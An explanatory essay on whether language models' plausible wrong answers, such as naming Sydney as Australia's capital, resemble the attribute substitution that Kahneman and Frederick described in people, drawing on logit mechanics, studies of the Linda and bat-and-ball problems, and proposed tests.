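# Plausible Wrong Answers as Attribute Substitution in Language Models

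## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, which it learns to do from an enormous body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people often ask them factual questions. Many of their wrong answers fit the question. For example, a weak model might answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital is Canberra, but Sydney is an Australian city, and probably the first one most foreigners think of. Answering "Toronto," which is not in Australia, or "Tuesday," which is not a city, would be a far stranger mistake.

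One explanation comes from psychology, where Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that people who face a hard question often answer an easier, related one without noticing. They called this *attribute substitution*. The *target attribute* is the property the question asks about (here, being the capital). The *heuristic attribute* is the easier property that replaces it (here, being a large and famous city).

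Applied to language models, the hypothesis is that when a model cannot readily produce the answer that has the target attribute, it produces the one that stands out on an easier, correlated attribute. Nothing in the process flags the substitution, so the model produces the wrong answer as smoothly as it would a right one.

Fame is correlated with being a capital, as London, Paris, Tokyo and Cairo illustrate. A model that relied on fame alone would get these four right, and nobody could tell from those answers that it had no information about which cities are capitals. The shortcut becomes visible only where the most famous city is not the capital, as in Australia and most American states.

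The Sydney example is an illustration, and it is now dated because current leading models correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, also did so in a transcript in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024). Even a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tiny by present standards, names Canberra in a sample from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). After further training, the same model still named Canberra but called it the largest city in Australia, with over three million people. Canberra has fewer than half a million. The model had again confused the capital with the largest city, but this time it described the capital as the largest city instead of naming the largest city as the capital. A user on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, reported the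 original kind of error. In *Giving simple information like capital wrong*, miyannishar described asking a model for the capital of America and getting New York.

Leading models now make their mistakes on rarer facts and harder comparisons, such as the birthplace of a minor composer or which of two provincial towns has more inhabitants. The testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps a set of difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. When the set launched in November 2025, the best models answered 39% of the questions correctly, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm later made the set harder by removing questions that had become too easy, but by autumn 2026 the top score had still risen to 68%, according to *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

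### How a model gets from a question to an answer

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and "Canberra" and "Sydney" are each a single token. At every step, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. Calvin University's exercise *Logits in Causal Language Models* lets students see these scores.

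Teaching slides from a university in Lahore, LUMS (2026), lay out the whole loop with the prompt "The capital of Pakistan is". (It is Islamabad, and not the much larger Karachi.) Software cuts the prompt into tokens. The model scores every possible next token, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program chooses one token, adds it to the text and goes round again. The formula is the softmax:

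$$P(i)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only Canberra and Sydney were in the running, with logits of 5 and 3. Then $e^5$ is about 148.4 and $e^3$ about 20.1, so Canberra gets 148.4 / 168.5, or 88%, and Sydney the remaining 12%. With two candidates the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{Canberra})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{Canberra}}-z_{\text{Sydney}})}}$$

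The probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, so scores of 105 and 103 would give the same 88%. Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* makes this point when it says that relative scores matter. If Sydney's logit rises to 6 while Canberra's stays at 5, Canberra's probability drops to 27% and Sydney wins. A wrong answer can therefore win either because the right answer's logit is low or because its own is high, and the output looks the same in both cases.

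*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* gives a real example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, states the height in metres of Mount Bartle Frere in Queensland. After "1,", the model assigned a probability of 99.3% to "611" and 0.7% to "622", which corresponds to a gap of about 5 between the two logits.

The program may always take the top token, or it may draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the 88-to-12 case, random drawing gives Sydney about one time in eight, even though the model favours Canberra. This is one reason a model can get a question right today and wrong tomorrow. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

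The first token of a model's answer determines much of the rest. Once a model has written "New" in reply to a question about an American city, few answers remain. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty of Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model, as it answered trivia questions. Its uncertainty (how widely it spread its probability over possible tokens) peaked at the first answer token and fell sharply afterwards. Uncertainty at that token separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer.

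### Why there is nearly always something fluent to say

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so some token always has the highest probability, even when the model has little information about the answer. Training makes that token likely to fit the context. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, and large models seldom get them wrong, whereas arbitrary facts follow no such pattern. The same difference exists within a single sentence. Every text about any country's capital helps teach a model that a city's name follows "the capital of … is", but only texts about Australia can teach it that the city is Canberra, so the type of answer is easier to learn than the particular answer.

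Early models often got the type of answer wrong as well. *X-FACTR*, a 2020 study of fact completion in several languages, sorted their errors by hand. About a quarter of the errors just repeated the subject of the question, and in English another 8% were of the wrong type, such as a date where a place belonged. Sydney is a more sophisticated mistake than these because it is at least the right type of answer.

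A model can also decline to answer, but "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other and competes with the city names for probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests favor guessing, because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a blank or an error. Two OpenAI models show how much models can vary in how often they guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the two had about the same knowledge as measured by correct answers (24% for o4-mini and 22% for the later gpt-5-thinking-mini). But o4-mini declined 1% of the time and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and got only 26% wrong.

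The newest models still vary widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, then the most accurate model it had measured, got 67.2% of its hard questions right and gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest, or about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right. The number of plausible wrong answers therefore depends partly on how readily a model guesses. Attribute substitution is instead a claim about which answer a model gives when it does guess.

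### Facts and the parts of a transformer

Researchers usually break a simple fact into a *subject*, a *relation* and an *object*, such as (Australia, has as capital, Canberra). *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) takes such triplets from Wikidata, a public database, and turns them into prompts with templates like "[X] was born in [Y]", leaving the model to supply the object. In the Sydney error, the model keeps the subject but gets the object wrong. The hypothesis is that the error lies in the relation, and that the model responds as if the question had asked for a famous city of Australia.

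Nearly all current language models are *transformers* or close relatives of them. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the text and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component add to it. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to the current position. In "The capital of Australia is", for example, they can copy information from "capital" and "Australia" to the position of "is". *MLP layers* transform the information at a single position, and researchers think they hold much of a model's stored knowledge. After the last layer, one more calculation converts the sum at the final position into logits.

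The number of layers varies between models. *attoGPT Explorer*, a teaching tool that runs in a web browser, has one layer with two attention heads and fewer than a million parameters. The version of GPT-2 in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

Because the components' contributions are added together, we can measure how much a single one raises or lowers a given logit. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of patterns that researchers have extracted from models, lists one for "Australia" in the smallest GPT-2. It raises the logit of Canberra by 2.31, of Queensland by 2.23 and of Sydney by 2.16. On their own, these contributions would make the softmax split the probability between Canberra and Sydney 54 to 46, but the pattern sits in the residual stream before the first layer, and every later layer can still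 change the outcome. The word "Australia" alone evidently raises the logits of both cities almost equally, and the rest of the network has to use the word "capital" to tell them apart.

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, illustrate that separation with an American version of the example, the capital of Washington state. They read a provisional prediction at successive layers. Seattle, the big city, has a high probability throughout, while Olympia, the capital, gains probability only in the higher layers. Chuang and colleagues suppose that Seattle scores well because it is a syntactically plausible answer. Syntax cannot be the whole explanation, since Spokane and Tacoma are equally plausible syntactically, and fame is an obvious candidate for what sets Seattle apart.

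Something similar happens with multiple-choice questions, where the permitted answers are fixed in advance. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models bring the valid options, which are all answers of the right type, to the top of the ranking in the first half of their layers and settle on one of them later.

### Hallucination, closed-book tests and thinking

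False output from language models is generally called *hallucination*, but people use the word loosely. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes logical contradictions and fabricated content. The programmer Simon Willison approvingly quotes Mike Caulfield, a specialist in online verification, who objects that the word has become nearly worthless because people now apply it to any mistake a model makes.

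A *plausible wrong answer* names a real thing of the right type but the wrong one, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. An invented source, by contrast, does not exist. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, none of them correct. A model may also contradict text it has been given, for instance by miscounting the letters of a word in the question, but that is a failure of reading and has little to do with memory.

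Some plausible wrong answers look like poor candidates for substitution. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January (if its figures are read as day and month). All three are dates, as the question requires, but it is hard to say what easier question about Kalai any of them would answer.

*Factual recall* is the production of a fact from what a model learned in training. Researchers study it with *closed-book* tests, in which the model has no search tool or supplied text, so it can't read "Canberra" off a web page. In LLMpedia, an encyclopedia that language models write entirely from memory, DeepSeek V3.2's article *Canberra* and Llama 3.3-70B's parallel entry both identify the city as Australia's capital. Scores with and without search can differ a good deal. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports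 that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since overtaken by newer ones, scored 76.4% on closed-book questions and 83.8% on questions where it could search, though the two figures come from separate parts of the test.

A closed-book test may still allow *thinking*, also called chain of thought or reasoning, which is text that a model generates before its final answer. The model produces this text token by token, in the same loop as the answer, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Thinking can therefore bring up a fact that a quick reply would have missed, but it can also lead the model away from one. In a sample in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model asked for the capital of Greece first recalls Athens, then raises the possibility of another capital, and finally answers Thessaloniki.

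*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a sample that is more directly relevant to Australia. A model with 7 billion parameters was asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in. After a rambling passage, it answered Petersham, a Sydney suburb. The passage also mentions Sydney, "which is the capital", without hedging, though it hedges nearly everything else with "maybe" or "I think". One sample from a small model is weak evidence, but an unnoticed substitution would look much like this.

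## How was attribute substitution shown in people, and how well has it held up?

Kahneman and Frederick set out the theory of attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited*, a 2002 book chapter, and Kahneman explained it again that December in his Nobel lecture, published as *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002). The theory grew out of research from the 1970s, when Kahneman and Amos Tversky described *heuristics*, the rules of thumb people use to judge uncertain things. Their best-known article on the subject never defined the word, as Kahneman concedes in the lecture, and attribute substitution supplied the definition.

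One of Kahneman's examples is the question of what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year. Hardly anyone knows the figure, but most people can tell at once whether quick break-ups come easily to mind, and they may give a high or low figure accordingly. The target attribute is the break-up rate, and the heuristic attribute is the ease of thinking of examples.

People substitute one attribute for another only when the target attribute is hard to access, a related attribute comes to mind easily, and their own checking lets the swap through. Kahneman uses "System 1" as a label for the mental processes that produce quick impressions and "System 2" for the slower, deliberate ones that check them. A wrong answer requires both to fail. In his account, people who substitute understand the question but don't notice that they are answering a different one. When they do notice,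 they adjust the answer or drop it.

A visual illusion makes it easier to believe that people don't notice the substitution. Kahneman shows a picture of two horses that are the same size on the page and asks how large they are on the page. Viewers see one as larger because they respond to the size the horses would have in the three-dimensional scene. Painters and experienced photographers do better, but for everyone else the three-dimensional impression is the only one that comes to mind.

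The theory depends heavily on what comes to mind easily, or is "accessible", and Kahneman admits that there is no general theory of accessibility. The explanation would be circular if the only evidence that an attribute was accessible were that people used it. He replies that accessibility can be tested separately, because judgments of less accessible properties should take longer and should be disrupted more when people do something else at the same time, such as keeping a string of digits in memory.

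The definition excludes *anchoring*, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. An anchor makes one value of the target attribute more accessible, but it doesn't replace the target with another attribute.

### Tom W. and Linda

In Kahneman and Frederick's preferred test, one group of people judges the target attribute, a separate group judges the suspected heuristic attribute, and the researchers compare the averages. The second group's judgments measure the heuristic attribute independently, so the researchers don't have to infer it from the errors they want to explain.

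The classic case comes from Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who is intelligent, orderly, fond of corny puns and science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group estimated how many graduate students each field had. A third group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

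The researchers had written the sketch to make Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, and the correlation between the resemblance rankings and the estimated field sizes was −0.65 (on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 perfect opposition). They had also told people that a psychologist wrote the sketch while Tom was still at school, using dubious personality tests. With such poor evidence, a sensible forecaster would rely mostly on field size, so people should have tended to rank the fields Tom resembled most as less likely. Instead, their likelihood rankings matched the resemblance rankings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

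The psychology students knew roughly which fields were large and had the training to use that knowledge, so ignorance does not explain their failure to use it. According to Kahneman, the thought of doing so apparently occurred to almost none of them.

The other famous character is Linda, a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement". The second cannot be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

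$$P(A \text{ and } B)\le P(A)$$

Yet 89% of those who judged probability ranked the combined statement higher. So did 85% of those who judged resemblance, for whom that order is reasonable. Across all eight statements, the two groups' average rankings correlated at 0.99.

These correlations are striking, but they are between averages, over nine fields and eight statements. Averaging removes individual disagreement, so a correlation of 0.97 does not mean that each participant ranked by resemblance alone. Kahneman answers that the average ranks differed widely from item to item, which could not happen unless participants largely agreed.

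A more serious objection is that people may have taken "probable" to mean something like "fitting", and so answered the question as they understood it. Kahneman grants that this can happen. In another study, people's estimates of a basketball team's chance of winning had a correlation of 0.99 with ratings of relative strength, and people could reasonably read a question about who will win as one about who is better. But Kahneman finds it much less believable that educated adults understand probability to mean the same thing as similarity.

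The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that errors like the one about Linda came largely from ambiguous wording, including the word "and", and that they vanish when the question asks about frequencies ("how many out of a hundred women like Linda…"). He tested this with Kahneman and Barbara Mellers in 2001. Cheng, Fong and colleagues registered a plan in advance and repeated the study with 1,032 participants, varying whether the combined statement said "and" or "and are". The Linda error reappeared, so that finding, at least, has held up well. The pattern of results also supported Tversky and Kahneman's explanation that people judge by resemblance.

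### Happiness and dates

A study by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz (1988) has held up less well. The researchers asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the answers were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.012 according to Econlib, which quotes a later article by Kahneman and colleagues. When another sample answered the dating question first, the correlation was 0.66.

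Kahneman explains the result by saying that the question about dates brought up a feeling about one's love life, which students still had when they reached the harder question and reported in place of a judgment about their lives as a whole. Even if the result is taken at face value, students may not have replaced one question with the other. A student who had just been reminded of a lonely month might have given it extra weight in an honest overall judgment. A correlation of 0.66 means that the number of dates accounts for about 44% of the variation in reported happiness (0.66 squared), so much of the variation came from something else, though Kahneman thinks measurement error hides a closer relationship.

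When Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled the studies of such question-order effects in 2005, they found that earlier questions influenced judgments of life satisfaction only slightly, and inconsistently across studies.

This matters because Kahneman took the success of the dating study, and of a similar one about marriage, to suggest that people frequently make *ad hoc* substitutions, using whatever related attribute the situation brings up. A good deal of evidence supports resemblance as a general-purpose heuristic attribute. The evidence for ad hoc substitutions is weaker, and using a city's fame to decide whether it is a capital would be one of these.

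### The bat and the ball

The best-known puzzle in this literature takes one line of algebra. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? If the ball costs $x$ dollars, the bat costs $x + 1$, so

$$x+(x+1)=1.10,\qquad 2x=0.10,\qquad x=0.05$$

The ball costs five cents. Most people think of ten cents first, and many give that answer, although a ten-cent ball would mean a bat at $1.10 and a total of $1.20. Frederick found that 47 of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students got the problem wrong. Both groups did better than the participants in a meta-analysis of 118 studies, cited in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, of whom only 32% solved it.

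According to the usual account, people replace "the bat costs $1 more than the ball" with "the bat costs $1", and ten cents is the correct answer to that easier problem. This account fits the slogan about answering an easier question better than it fits Kahneman and Frederick's definition, because both problems ask about the same attribute, the price of the ball, and differ only in one premise. Kahneman uses the puzzle mainly to show how lightly people check their first thoughts.

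Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé tested the account directly in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013). They gave 248 psychology students a standard puzzle and a control version without the phrase "more than", in which a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2. Of the students, 98% solved the control but only 21% solved the standard version, and 99.5% of the wrong answers to the standard version were the predicted ten cents. People who were merely confused would have given more varied answers.

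The students also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Those who answered "ten cents" were significantly less confident in that answer than in their answer to the control question about the price of the banana. This is evidence against the idea that people don't notice the substitution at all, which predicts equal confidence in both answers.

Machalani, Gallant and colleagues (2020), in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University in Montreal. The drop in confidence appeared again, and students who solved the puzzle were almost equally confident on both versions. But the error rate was quite different, with 50.4% solving the standard version and 43.9% giving the predicted wrong answer. Machalani and colleagues suspect that some students had met such puzzles before, perhaps while preparing for graduate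 entrance tests. This is likely, since the puzzle is now famous, and people who have seen it before do slightly better. No single percentage therefore describes how often people make the mistake.

It is less clear what the lower confidence means. Machalani and colleagues point out that a self-reported rating may not measure sensitivity to substitution at all. The standard puzzle has an extra phrase and looks more like a trick, and either could make people hesitate. The successful students' steady confidence doesn't rule this out, because they had worked out the answer and could check it. *Second guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) therefore examined how specific the error detection is, that is, whether people feel only a vague unease or have some sense of what is wrong with "ten cents".

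Any doubt people feel often fails to change their answer. Meyer and Frederick (2023) reported 59 new studies of the bat-and-ball problem, with more than 72,000 participants, and tried many ways of making people think again. Some people corrected themselves, but the mistake often persisted, even when simple arithmetic contradicted it. In one case highlighted by the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd in his review, *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants still answered ten cents after being told it was wrong.

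This is a problem for the idea that people simply answer a different question by accident. On Kahneman's account, they should revise or abandon the answer once they notice the discrepancy. A defender could reply that someone who hears "ten cents is wrong" learns only that they made a mistake, and may still not see which premise they changed. That defence is weaker for people who have the contradicting arithmetic in front of them. Some online participants were no doubt careless, but Meyer and Frederick distinguish "the careless" from "the hopeless", who persist in their error.

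Their results also suggest a more ordinary route to the error. Most people seem to get ten cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and according to Byrd they are often aware of having done so. A step that people can describe is quite different from what happens with the horses, where they get the wrong impression without working anything out. The subtraction also doesn't prove that someone has misread the puzzle, because a person might remember the sentence perfectly and still subtract.

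Meyer and Frederick also tested what they call the "approximate checker" hypothesis, which could explain why checking doesn't help. Suppose someone answers that the ball costs ten cents and the bat costs a dollar. The total is correct, but the difference is 90 cents instead of a dollar, which is close enough that a person who checks loosely may accept it. They found that people hold on to a wrong intuition more when it is approximately correct. If this explanation is right, some people who err have considered the right question, but their standard for an acceptable answer is too low.

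Nor does a right answer show that someone overcame a wrong first thought. In studies where participants thought aloud, Byrd and colleagues found that between roughly 20% and 80% of correct answers on such tests came without any visible reflection, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. Meyer and Frederick doubt that most correct answers are intuitive, and the two sides have not settled how often it happens or how people do it. The puzzle has become a poor emblem for a theory in which a fast system errs and a slow one corrects it. (Language models have their own record on puzzles of this sort, which raises different problems because they may have read the solution.)

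### When fame is good evidence

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, has long objected to treating heuristics mainly as sources of error. In 2002, he and Daniel Goldstein described the *recognition heuristic*. If you are asked which of two cities has more inhabitants and have heard of only one, the heuristic is to choose the one you know. A foreigner who has heard of Philadelphia but not Allentown will correctly choose Philadelphia.

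This works because newspapers, films and football fixtures mention large cities more than small ones, so recognition carries real information about size. Its value for a given set of questions is easy to state:

$$\alpha=\frac{R}{R+W}$$

Here $R$ is the number of pairs in which the recognised city is the larger one, and $W$ is the number in which it is not. Both counts exclude pairs where the person recognises both cities or neither. If the recognised city is larger in 80 pairs out of 100, $\alpha$ is 0.8, so a person with no other information does better by choosing the recognised city than by guessing, which would be right with probability 0.5.

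*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) summarises Gigerenzer's programme as holding that a bias often results when people apply a sound heuristic in the wrong setting. For example, guessing that the most famous city is the capital works well for countries but badly for American states, where the largest city is the capital in only about a third of cases.

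Gigerenzer had also argued in 1991 that heuristics and biases explain little, since experimenters can make these illusions disappear by changing how they ask the question. Kahneman replies that his theory predicts when they will disappear. A person overrides an intuition if a rule that contradicts it comes to mind early enough, and researchers know a fair amount about what brings such rules to mind. For example, people reason more statistically about games of chance than about personalities, and they make more use of base rates when told to think like statisticians than when told to think like psychologists. When a simplified Linda problem set the two critical statements side by side, error rates fell sharply among people with statistical training but stayed high among others.

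The disagreement is smaller than it may seem. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1974 that heuristics are in general "quite useful", and Gigerenzer does not deny that they sometimes fail. The two camps differ over how to describe a person who picks the famous city. That person may have lost track of the question and judged fame instead of the target. Or they may understand the question, know that they lack the answer, and use fame as evidence for it. Either person would say "Philadelphia", but someone using fame as evidence should be less sure than someone who knows the answer, and should give up the guess when they meet better evidence. The Tom W. participants look more like the first kind of person, since they already had better evidence and didn't use it.

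### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports what is probably the closest human counterpart to the Sydney error. The researchers asked people whether the most populous city in each of the 50 states was the state capital. Philadelphia, for example, is the most populous city in Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg, a much smaller city. Three groups answered: 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton, and 33 other people from MIT, who also rated their confidence.

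Most students at two of the most selective universities in the United States wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, though for many of them the question was about a large state in their own country. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019) quotes one of the researchers as saying that only about a third of MIT students answered correctly. He attributes the mistake to Philadelphia's being large and well known.

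People who wrongly said yes rated themselves about as confident as people who correctly said no. They would probably have been noticeably less confident if they had thought they were guessing from fame, which suggests they didn't notice the substitution. But the ratings come from only 33 people, and someone may know they are relying on a cue and still trust it too much.

Prelec and colleagues also asked everyone to predict how others would vote. The yes voters expected nearly everybody to agree with them, while the no voters expected to be in the minority. So those who knew about Harrisburg generally also knew that Philadelphia was a tempting answer, while those who chose Philadelphia seem to have had little idea that the question could mislead people.

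The researchers used this difference to get the right answer from a crowd that is mostly wrong. Their method chooses whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. Most people voted yes on Philadelphia, but fewer than predicted, so the method picks no. Across their three studies of state capitals, it made 48% fewer wrong decisions than a simple majority vote.

Their own explanation of the Philadelphia vote is closer to Gigerenzer's view than to Kahneman's. They say that one cannot blame the majority's failure on flawed reasoning, and they support this with a model in which everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose that common knowledge, such as Philadelphia's size, makes the odds 7 to 5 that it is the capital. Each person also receives one private piece of evidence. If Philadelphia really were the capital, that evidence would favour yes for 20 people in 21. If it were not, the evidence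 would still favour yes for two people in three, because so much of what people hear about Philadelphia would sound the same either way. By Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to update a probability on new evidence, a person whose evidence favours yes should hold that

$$P(\text{capital}\mid\text{yes})=\frac{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

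In the real world, where Harrisburg is the capital, two-thirds of these ideal reasoners would therefore vote "yes" with 67% confidence, and the rest would vote "no" with 83% confidence. Most of a crowd can thus be wrong without anyone using attribute substitution.

The model shows that a majority for the famous city is not by itself evidence of attribute substitution. It does not show that real voters reason this way, and its no voters are somewhat more confident than its yes voters, whereas the real groups were about equally confident. Unlike the Tom W. study, the experiment did not measure the heuristic attribute separately. Nobody rated the 50 cities for fame to test whether the ratings predicted the yes votes.

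It also put the tempting answer into the question. Participants only had to accept or reject Philadelphia. Someone who must name a capital unprompted has to come up with a candidate first, and the mistakes can be odder. In American general-knowledge results described in Discover's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980*, 30% of people gave Baghdad as the capital of Afghanistan, and 21% gave Budapest as the capital of India. Baghdad is in Iraq, so the people who gave it cannot have been picking the most famous city in Afghanistan. News reports of two American wars had probably linked Baghdad with Afghanistan in their minds. Budapest is harder to explain by fame or news. Perhaps, as Discover suggests, the name made people think of Buddhists.

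## What would show that a language model does the same, and what else could explain its errors?

A model, like a person, could name Sydney as Australia's capital for more than one reason, so the hypothesis needs to be stated in a form that evidence could count against.

The claim that a language model substitutes one question for another has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the model errs as if it had answered a different question. For example, when it gets a capital wrong, it names the city it would have given if asked about famous cities. On the strong reading, the model actually computes the answer to that other question internally and gives it as its reply. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test the weak reading, but testing the strong one requires looking inside the network.

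The weak reading can be true without the strong one, because different processes can produce the same answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper about using psychological tests on models, describes a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that did badly on most tasks but beat both humans and GPT-4 on a difficult test about social blunders. It succeeded because of a rigid tendency to assume that the characters didn't know something, which that test happened to reward.

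### Effort, intuition and awareness

Some parts of Kahneman's account, such as effort, have no obvious counterpart in a model. People turn to an easier question partly because the hard one takes work, whereas a model puts every token through the same stack of layers, however hard the question.

Language models make some humanlike errors. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT whether a woman in a colourful coat who sits reading in a café is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The second cannot be more likely, but ChatGPT chose it in 18 of 20 trials, as did 10 of 20 people. The researchers had meant to use the Linda problem, but ChatGPT began to answer it correctly the day after one of them posted about its failure. Since a language model doesn't need to save effort or fear losses,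 Suri and colleagues suggest that patterns in language may be enough to produce such errors, perhaps partly in people too.

If "easier" can't mean less work, researchers need to define it by something else they can measure. They could call an attribute easier if the model answers questions about it more reliably or settles on those answers in an earlier layer.

"System 1" and "System 2" are also only loose analogies when applied to models. People switch between quick impressions and deliberate checking as the situation demands. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that models don't make this switch by themselves in the same way. Developers can set reasoning effort anywhere from none to high, which lets researchers compare the same model's answers with and without thinking.

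It is also unclear what it would mean for a model not to notice a substitution. Researchers can measure how much probability the model gave its answer, or whether it expressed doubt. Asking the model what it relied on is less useful. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) inferred from a model's choices which attributes were driving them. In a hospital task with six attributes, the reconstruction for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched 84.7% of new choices. When asked, the model named an attribute that agreed with the reconstruction only 64.4% of the time.

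### A definition and four tests

A definition can do without all three. On the weak reading, a model's wrong answer is a case of attribute substitution if it meets four conditions:

1. The wrong answer is a good answer to an easier question that researchers can name in advance.
2. The answer moves when the heuristic attribute changes and the target attribute stays the same.
3. The model had the target fact available, meaning that it can state the fact in some other setting.
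4. The error becomes rarer when something makes the model use that fact.

Researchers have to name the easier question in advance, because anyone can invent one that fits the answer afterwards. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave 1 January as Adam Kalai's birthday. That date correctly answers "When does the year begin?", but substituting that question is not a plausible explanation for the error.

The heuristic attribute is easy to change when the prompt supplies it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* illustrates this with GPT-5-mini choosing between drugs. Researchers can delete the evidence about one attribute or make the options equal on it, while leaving everything else the same. But Sydney's fame is spread over millions of training documents, so researchers can only make the city more or less prominent in the prompt.

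*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a suitable set of 100 prompts, such as "The capital of the country containing Toronto is". Replacing Toronto with Hamilton would keep Ottawa as the right answer but remove the famous wrong answer from the prompt. However, few people would ask the question that way if Toronto were the capital, so naming Toronto may also discourage the model from giving it as the answer.

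In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) explicitly tested attribute substitution on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer programs. They took 90 requests for simple arithmetic functions, all of which Codex could fulfil, and asked it to give each function a misleading name. For example, a function that adds its inputs might have to be called "product_plus_2". When the name appeared in the description, only 4.4% of the programs were correct, and 80% did what the name suggested. When the name came before the description, 52% did what it suggested.

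Codex had solved every request without the name, so ignorance cannot explain these failures. The experiment meets the first three conditions fairly well, although nobody showed that following the name was easier for Codex. Jones and Steinhardt say that programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, may match their names more often than their descriptions. If so, the name was good evidence of what a programmer wanted, and relying on it was more like using Gigerenzer's recognition heuristic than making a mistake.

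Another of their experiments more plausibly involves an easier question. They asked Codex for code that deletes only files that use *all* the software packages on a list. With one or two packages, Codex was right on 90% of the prompts. With three or more, at least 80% of the time it wrote code that would delete the wrong files, and as the list grew, its code increasingly checked for only the first package. Codex is long obsolete, and writing a program differs from recalling a fact, but the procedure would also suit factual questions.

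The third condition distinguishes substitution from ignorance, but it is easy to test badly. For example, a model that guesses between two cities has an even chance of picking Canberra.

Thinking also does not reliably make a model use a fact. In the Greek example from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, the model recalled Athens but still answered Thessaloniki. It had also noted that Athens is much larger, so size cannot explain the error. A cleaner test would state the relevant fact in the prompt, or warn that the capital may not be the largest city, and compare the effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

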